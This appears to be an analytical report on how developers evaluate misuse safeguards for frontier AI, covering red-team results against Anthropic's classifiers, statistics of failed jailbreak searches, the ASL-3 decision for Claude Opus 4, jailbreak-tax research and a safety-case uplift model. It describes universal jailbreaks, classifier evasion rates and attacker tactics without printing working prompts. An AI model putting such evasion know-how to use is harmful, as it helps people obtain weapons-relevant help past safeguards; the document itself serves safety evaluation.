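Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was safer but took more compute, so their final system first uses a very small classifier, which reads the main model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger one. Together, the classifiers use about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

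During a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own reconstruction of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement had already happened.

Paid red teamers attacked four successive systems, using eight questions for each. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's on more than five questions. A universal jailbreak had to do this on all eight.

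| System | Attack prompts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by paid red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per prompt, but that rate is based on this single discovery. If each prompt were an independent trial, and the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system, a search of this size would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the search would still find at most one about 12% of the time. The improvement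 may well be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

The two-stage system is the most informative case. Paid red teamers sent it more than half a million prompts without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that red teamers with more expertise, working outside the programme, did find universal jailbreaks for it, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. If nobody had brought in those experts, the two-stage system would, like the final one, have no known universal jailbreak.

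### How much a failed search should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a universal jailbreak exists within reach of the attackers in question. Let s be the power of the search, which is the probability that it would find such a jailbreak if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

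P(jailbreak exists | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose that p is 90% and s is 70%. Then

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.37 ≈ 73%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems like this one, 90 have a universal jailbreak, and the search finds it in 63 of them and misses it in 27. The other ten have none. The search therefore finds no universal jailbreak in 37 systems, 27 of which can still be broken.

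A more powerful search lowers the probability further, but s has to be very high before a clean result is reassuring.

| Power of the search | Probability that a jailbreak exists after a clean result, starting from 90% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 86% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

Published defences have a poor record once testers adapt to them, which supports a starting probability as high as 90%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen defences they examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke twelve defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. A few defences survive. According to *Laundering AI Authority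 with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, has held up in tests, but it works poorly for large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

Most of these defences came from research papers, and the testers attacked them one at a time, sometimes with access to the model's weights. A company that combines several safeguards and keeps the weights private should do better. But the AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including those of leading companies, so 90% still seems reasonable for a new system of the usual kind.

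### What makes a search powerful

The power of a search is harder to estimate than the starting probability. Cunningham and colleagues' results offer a rough check on the 70% in the example. People eventually found universal jailbreaks in three of their four systems. The paid red teamers found them in two of those three, a success rate of 67%, and missed them in the two-stage system. The three systems served as unplanned positive controls of the kind Kaur recommends. Three cases are very few, and the estimate is probably too high because it leaves out any system whose jailbreak nobody has found yet. The final system also received fewer attack prompts than any of the others.

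The number of searchers matters a great deal. If each has an independent chance q of finding a universal jailbreak, then n searchers will find at least one with probability

s = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the public challenge, one of 339 participants succeeded. At that rate, a group of 183, the size of the invited search, would have had a 42% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and a group of 2,000 would have had a 99.7% chance. A rate based on one success is very uncertain, but the comparison shows why release is a harder test than a red-team exercise. Even if only a small fraction of a popular model's users try to jailbreak it, they can far outnumber the red-teamers.

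Total hours can be misleading because many short attempts are not equivalent to a long one. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 11 hours each, but nobody passed all eight levels in less than 33 hours. Much of the total therefore came from people who stopped well short of 33 hours, and many of them probably tried the same things. A developer could make such results easier to interpret by reporting how many people spent at least 50 or 100 hours.

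Skill matters too, as the two-stage system showed. The AI Security Institute reports that its joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic calculates that its top 2025 bounty of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. But most participants win nothing. Averaged over the estimated hours, the prize money comes to about $20 an hour for the invited search and $15 for the public challenge. This may be enough for hobbyists and people who want to make a name for themselves, but it is unlikely to attract many top professionals. Someone who wanted to build a weapon or sell jailbreaks to criminals might be willing to invest much more. Sharma and colleagues concede that their participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

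The invited red teamers had better access than an ordinary attacker would. They received a description of the system and feedback on their first submission, and they could trigger the classifiers repeatedly. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate an account that did this. An hour of authorised red-teaming is therefore probably more productive than an hour of a criminal's time, which makes the search more likely to find jailbreaks that a lone attacker could find.

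Developers can also automate the search. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6*, its report on that model's safety testing, that it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal jailbreaks, equal to about 80 years on one chip. Without results from a positive control, this figure is hard to convert into a value for s.

A failed search is much better evidence against easy jailbreaks than against difficult ones. Suppose that the 90% in the earlier example consists of a 45% chance that the easiest universal jailbreak takes an expert about a day to find and a 45% chance that it takes several months. Suppose also that the search would find the first kind 95% of the time and the second 45% of the time, which averages to the same 70%. After a clean result, the possibilities look like this:

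| Easiest universal jailbreak | Before the search | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an expert about a day | 45% | 6% |
| Takes an expert several months | 45% | 67% |
| Does not exist | 10% | 27% |

The probability that some jailbreak exists is still 73%, but an easy one is now unlikely. The developer has therefore learned quite a lot from the search about how much time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards, which is what matters for an adequacy claim that concerns only novices.

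### Expert hours as a measure of progress

The best outside evidence on how hard safeguards are to evade comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They took 10 minutes to find one for the first system, using a method that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

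The institute credits faster repair of known jailbreaks and extra layers of protection, such as Constitutional Classifiers and closer monitoring. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Progress has also been uneven. The institute found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quotes the time for its best-defended subject may therefore give a false impression of how well it defends the others.

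A newer result suggests that stronger protection has spread to hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Because this test concerned hacking, comparing its six hours with the seven for biology can't show whether safeguards have improved or worsened.

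These figures are good evidence that some developers have made jailbreaks take much longer to find. They cannot be evidence that a system has no universal jailbreak, because the institute can only time successful searches, and every figure in the series comes from a system its experts broke.

Two systems are also too few to establish a rate of progress. The time a red team needs could fall as it gains experience and better tools, even if the safeguards stay the same. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire something similar, a measure based on hours of expert labour will overstate the protection the same safeguards still provide.

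The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but an expert may post one online that novices can use. Any estimate of the harm from jailbreaks therefore has to include how long they take to find, how often they become public, and how quickly the developer responds.

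## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards switched on before the threshold was proved

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy called these protections the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard and required them once a model crossed the policy's threshold for helping novices obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

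Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards because Anthropic's policy exempted only models it had shown to be far enough below the threshold, as it had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company then decided to apply them to its next top model, Claude Opus 4, even if it had not finished working out whether they were needed, partly to get practice before they became essential. It said it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

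On the same day, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities in this area. So doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold was enough to justify switching the safeguards on, but Anthropic needed a positive argument that they were adequate before it could rely on them.

### How hard it is to prove uplift

Anthropic's threshold concerned what the model enables other people to do. Let Y be the quality of the weapons plan that a novice produces. The model's uplift is then

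U = E[Y with the model] / E[Y without the model],

where E is the average over novices. An alarming conversation with the model says little about the top of this fraction and nothing about the bottom, since the novice might have found the same information online. Estimating both takes two comparable groups of people.

Anthropic reported its testing of Opus 4 in a system card, which distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

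Anthropic ran one trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 without safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. All the participants made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

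Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the threshold out. This was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's average score, which came from only a few people. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the 63% scored with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 2.86. The stated margin of error on the control score was 13 percentage points, and a score at the bottom of that range would have put the uplift above 5.

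The trial was also badly suited to proving that a model had crossed the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have meant only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic gave an alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, perfect plans would have reached only 0.75.

The other tests gave mixed results.

| Evaluation | Line set in advance | Opus 4's result |
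|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Sensitive questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Four tests of laboratory-related skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

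The 83% was the best of five attempts. On the 33 sensitive questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's experts questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers.

None of this measures how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters. Measuring actual success would take far more people. Suppose 1% of novices could complete such a project without a model and 5% could with one. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also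 have to use a harmless substitute, because no responsible researcher would let participants finish the real project.

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the policies of six large developers. All six use some version of the same threshold, significant help for people with limited expertise, but they have no agreed definition of "significant". They also measure uplift from different starting points. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, OpenAI with those of 2021, and Amazon with whatever is publicly available now. Under Amazon's approach, a model can become much more dangerous without its measured uplift rising if competitors' models improve equally fast. The Forum concludes that a single evaluation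 is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

Most developers had not tried to measure uplift directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

The simple version of the asymmetry therefore fails for thresholds of this kind, because one demonstration cannot prove that a model has crossed them. Proving uplift is still easier than proving that safeguards are adequate. Uplift is an average over a population, so a larger trial measures it more precisely, and the people in the control group are not trying to distort the result.

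### "Robust to persistent attempts"

Anthropic's policy set seven criteria for robustness. The company's two reports of May 2025 offered evidence for each.

| Criterion | What the policy required | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A compelling case that Anthropic had sufficiently mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity experts; the details are internal |
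| Defence in depth | Several layers, each designed to catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, bounties, and a watch on forums and black markets |
| Red-teaming | A demonstration that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe | Attacks on earlier classifiers, automated tests of the new ones, and bounties |
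| Rapid remediation | Proof that Anthropic will find and fix breaches promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk | An experiment in retraining classifiers |
| Monitoring | Advance specification of what evidence would show that risk is acceptable, and regular reviews | A list of developments to watch, with corrective action within 30 days if one undermines the argument |
| Trusted users | Rules for exempting some users, and equally good controls on them | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
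| Third-party environments | Documentation that models on partners' platforms meet the other criteria | Internal documents |

Some of these criteria describe activities, which an auditor could check quickly. A company can satisfy "defence in depth" by building several layers of safeguards, even if the same attack gets through all of them, and it can satisfy the last criterion by writing documents.

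The criteria on red-teaming and remediation require results, since attacks must fail and repairs must come in time. The threat modelling criterion does too, because the company must have found the important threats as well as looked for them. The criterion on trusted users requires both an activity (setting rules) and a result (equivalent protection). Only criteria about results bear directly on the adequacy claim, and they are also much harder to meet. In a table matching its measures to the criteria, Anthropic answers the red-teaming criterion with "red-teaming during research and development", "pre-deployment red-teaming" and a bounty programme, which shows that the company did the work but not what it found.

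Anthropic's longer report gives test results, but the best of them come from earlier classifiers, including those that four participants beat in the public challenge. Anthropic warns that the new classifiers might be easier to get past because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. It relied more on automated tests for the new version. In these tests, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also stopped 98.3% of the successful attacks collected in earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming.

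These figures are good evidence that the new classifiers were no worse against old attacks. They are weaker evidence about new attacks, and ten thousand variations on 25 questions are not independent trials. The policy itself did not define what would count as passing. A footnote says that the red-teaming criterion does not specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, so "highly unlikely" was not quantified.

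The evidence on fixing jailbreaks was more specific. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though releasing it could take days. In the experiment, retraining sharply reduced the success of later attacks, but the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even a fast fix helps only after the company learns of the jailbreak.

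Anthropic's most testable prediction was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. It argued that a novice would keep losing access, because they would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. But an attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked, and someone with a private jailbreak would not have to wait at all. Anthropic thought a private jailbreak was unlikely, because the attacker would have to find the method well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists looking for the same thing.

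### What Anthropic took the standard to mean

Anthropic said that it could not make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe. It therefore took "robust" to mean that it had identified the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way, and it did not try to show that every attack would fail. It acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, but argued that the policy's provisions for monitoring and repair were based on the assumption that some defences would fail.

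This reading narrows the set of attacks the claim covers. Anthropic did not design the safeguards to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or to keep the model from revealing single facts that are easy to find. It also provisionally left out attackers who need only a short conversation, though it admitted it was unsure how common they would be. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers at first screened only for biological ones.

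The narrower claim is more credible, and probably more useful, than a promise to stop everything. Before ASL-3, almost anyone could find a working universal jailbreak online, and making that difficult is an achievement. But Anthropic treated the model as dangerous because it could not rule that out, then released it even though it also could not rule out that someone would break the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about the safeguards, it would never have released a model near the threshold.

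The few jailbreaks testers found before the release extracted relevant information. Anthropic said it had identified effective remedies for all of them, and that the information was usually much worse than an unprotected model would have given, though this varied.

### The jailbreak tax

That last point supports a premise in both of Anthropic's reports, that a jailbreak is unlikely to give an attacker much uplift if it makes the model substantially less capable. A developer who could count on this would not need to stop every jailbreak.

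Anthropic tested the premise in a second trial. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

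The unprotected group served as a positive control, showing that eight people per group were enough to detect a large uplift, but a smaller uplift could easily have gone unnoticed. The trial covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would weaken the model as much.

Research published a month earlier had already given a reason for that caution. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know how good a jailbroken model's answers are, which is difficult to judge when the questions are about weapons. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. They defined the tax as

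tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy of the original model,

counting only the cases in which the jailbreak got an answer. A tax of zero means that the attacker gets the model's full ability.

The tax varied widely across the eight kinds of attack that Nikolić and colleagues tried. One reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others caused almost no loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest loss was 26%. Attacks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes. They also compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that the more capable versions did not lose less accuracy.

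Attackers can choose jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance only slightly, so the average reduction across jailbreaks offers little protection. Defenders could still hope that classifiers catch those jailbreaks, and that any jailbreak elaborate enough to get past good classifiers would also make the model perform worse.

A year after Opus 4's release, Anthropic researchers undermined that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. This contradicts the earlier finding that capability makes no difference, perhaps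 because the newer models can follow convoluted prompts that defeated the older ones.

The result for the strongest attack, an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute had announced in February 2026, matters more than the averages. On the three models that Anthropic protected with its classifiers, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The most capable configuration lost about 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers did not reduce accuracy any further.

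In Anthropic's first trial, novices with unprotected Opus 4 scored 63%. If a jailbreak reduced that score by 33.1%, they would score about 42%, the same as novices using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3 protections. If it reduced the score by 7.7%, they would score 58%, and the safeguards would have removed very little of the model's help. These figures are only a rough illustration, because a loss in accuracy on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to weapons plans.

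Some of the jailbreak tax remains. Zhu and colleagues found larger performance losses on questions that require more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test in which the model carried out a longer biology task. They studied only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Even so, they advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, and not to assume reduced uplift without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

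Anthropic's argument of May 2025 does not fail without the premise that jailbreaks weaken the model, because it rested mainly on jailbreaks being rare and quickly fixed. The premise mattered more for the attackers Anthropic had set aside, those who need only a short period of help. Anthropic had argued that its safeguards still reduced the risk from these attackers because most jailbreaks seemed to weaken the model, "often very significantly". That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. Within a year, better models and a better attack had made it unsafe to rely on, though neither change involved a fault in the safeguards.

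### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI rated "High" capability for biological risk, which in OpenAI's policy means it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Yet the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this and chose the rating as a precaution.

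OpenAI's evidence about ChatGPT agent was as mixed as Anthropic's. The agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on one set of virology questions. On ten very hard biology questions chosen because they require extensive searching, it got four right, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version without refusal training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no uplift trial for OpenAI.

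OpenAI mainly argued that small improvements add up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the one before it might never notice that its models had crossed the threshold, so OpenAI decided to consider the improvements together. This is a good reason for caution that does not depend on any single test.

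In August, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating, again without definitive evidence. Once a company has switched its safeguards on, it has less reason to pay for the large trial that would settle whether it needs them. The safeguards are therefore likely to stay, as Herley's password rules did.

The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors on conversations and took action against users who broke its rules. Outside testers attacked these safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety took part, and that 16 of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Red teams also found seven universal exploits. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to deploy fixes before the release.

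The UK AI Security Institute did part of this work. According to OpenAI, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again, with meetings roughly every week from May until after the launch. This is better than a single test at the end, but the resulting list of repaired weaknesses is ambiguous. Finding seven universal exploits may mean that the testers were good and the system is now much safer, or that the system had so many weaknesses that plenty remain.

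Biologists who count wild animals have a method that could help to separate the two. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. If two red teams working independently find n₁ and n₂ exploits, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose each team finds seven exploits. If five are the same, the estimated total is about ten, and the teams have already found nine. If only one is the same, the estimate is 49, and they have found 13. The formula assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Developers would also have to keep the teams apart and give them the same version of the system, which is hard to do while repairing it every week.

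## An example safety case: from red-team effort to an estimate of harm

Anthropic's policy did not say how long safeguards had to withstand a red team before they counted as robust. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), published in the month Claude Opus 4 came out, proposed a way to work this out. Three of its six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper uses a hypothetical developer, so it presents a method rather than findings about a real system.

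### From "no attack works" to a limit on harm

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds. The objective has to be an outcome, so showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests isn't enough. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on fixed design rules. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do.

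In February 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which sets out five steps for developers:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep certain people off the system altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
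3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and have third parties produce or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

If a red team reports that a jailbreak took 50 hours, the difficult last step is deciding whether 50 hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way, though not the only one, to set such a threshold.

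Clymer and colleagues do this by changing the claim. In its strict form, the adequacy claim was

∀a ∈ A(T, B), harm(a) < h,

which a single attack could refute. Their hypothetical developer claims instead that

expected harm added by the model per year < T,

where T is now a limit on harm, not a type of attacker. Harm could mean deaths or financial damage.

A successful jailbreak doesn't refute the second claim. The developer records how long it took to find, then estimates how many attackers would have persisted that long and what they would have achieved. A failed search suggests that evading the safeguards takes at least as long as the search did. The developer now has to show only that attacks take long enough to keep the expected harm low, not that every attack fails.

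The claim covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. It also covers only one route to harm, the one experts have identified as dangerous. An attempt counts if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### Measuring how long evasion takes

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover every stage of the route to harm, in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. The people who build the safeguards must not see it, since they might tune the safeguards to those requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes but must justify them, for instance by training the safeguards equally thoroughly on both kinds.

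The red team consists of members of the public, who take part through a bounty programme, and contractors with a record of evading safeguards. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they expose, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. They should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a jailbreak that would delay a release. Red-teamers may reword the requests, tackle them in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as long as a novice could do the same. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give.

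Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. A red-teamer who fulfils one request every ten hours is probably finding a new trick each time, whereas one who fulfils none for 100 hours and then all of them in an afternoon has probably found a universal jailbreak. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested. Clymer and colleagues think this extrapolation is difficult, so they recommend that red-teaming continue for as long as the model is in use.

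Two safeguards need special treatment, and one is patching. The hypothetical company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests before the next update. The evaluation therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, on the assumption that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. That assumption is questionable because an attacker could ask a hundred questions on the first day and save the answers, although those answers wouldn't help with problems that came up later.

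The other is account bans. If the developer kept banning red-teamers, the red-teamers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. In the main evaluation, the developer instead leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team helps to set the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. If opening a new account takes three days and a red-teamer would have been banned ten times, the developer adds 30 days to that person's evasion time. Because the second red team cannot break the law, experts must also estimate how much faster a criminal could open new accounts.

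### From time to harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, a calculation that turns evasion time into expected harm. Experts on the threat estimate four quantities:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected harm from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
- p_none(t), an attacker's chance of success after time t if the company does not release the model

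They use capability tests to estimate p_pre(t), the chance of success with the unguarded model, and Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes to that model per unit of time. The safeguard evaluation supplies E(r), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

For any of the three situations (no model, an unguarded model or a guarded one), the expected yearly harm is

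R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral multiplies the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attackers who stop at that point, and adds up the results. The uplift of the guarded model is the harm with it minus the harm without it:

U = R(post) − R(none).

The remaining unknown is p_post(t), the chance of success with the guarded model. It comes from the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

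An attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests with the unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) with the guarded one, so the safeguards delay the attacker without changing what the attacker can eventually learn from the model. The published formula for R(none) contains p_pre, which must be a misprint, since the definitions require p_none.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year to cause some unspecified harm, and each success causes one unit of it. Eighty percent of the attackers give up after one month, and the rest after six. Their chances of success are as follows.

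| | After one month | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0 | Not needed | 2% |
| With the unguarded model | 1% | 4% | 10% |

Now suppose that the safeguards cost every attacker three months. Those who give up after one month never get any help. Those who persist for six have three months left to use the model, which gives them a 4% chance of success. The expected yearly harm is then

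R(none) = 20 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.08

R(pre) = 20 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.56

R(post) = 20 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 0.16.

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.48 to 0.08. If T is 0.1, the developer may release the guarded model but not the unguarded one. Every persistent attacker in this example gets past the safeguards, yet the safeguards are adequate by the developer's definition. (With the misprinted formula, the uplift would be 0.16 − 0.56 = −0.40, as if releasing the model prevented harm.)

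The average evasion time isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose that half of the attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need six months. The average is still three months, but half of the attackers now do as well as they would with an unguarded model. The uplift is 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20, two and a half times as high. So E(r) has to be a distribution, and a developer should examine the fastest red-teamers closely.

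The equation can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. If they delayed persistent attackers by five months, the attackers would have one month left and a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% without the model, so the uplift would be negative. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep trying to use the model however long it takes. Some might waste their time this way, but a cautious developer should assume that attackers do at least as well as they would without the model.

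### When the safeguards suddenly fail

If someone posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can use without effort, E(r) falls to zero and the uplift in the example returns to 0.48, nearly five times the limit. No red-team exercise before release can rule this out. Clymer and colleagues therefore make the speed of the developer's response part of the safety case. They assume the developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of finding that risk is on course to exceed T.

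They use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough. Attackers start at random times, and on a chosen day all the safeguards stop working. Attackers who are partway through keep the chance of success they have built up, and from then on progress as fast as they would with the unguarded model. Averaging many runs shows how the yearly rate of harm changes. The rate doesn't jump at once, because attackers still need time to finish. With the example settings, it takes three months to pass T, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare.

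Other settings give the developer less time to respond. In the invented example, suppose that each attempt succeeds or fails on the day the attacker gives up. During the first month after the jailbreak appears, the uplift rises from 0.08 to 0.24 as attackers who work for only a month get more and more help. It then stays level until the end of the third month, because the persistent attackers who finish during that period had already got past the safeguards on their own. Between the third and sixth months it rises to 0.48. The developer therefore has more than three months to respond if the limit T is 0.3, but a one-month response is too slow if T is 0.1, because the uplift passes that limit during the first month.

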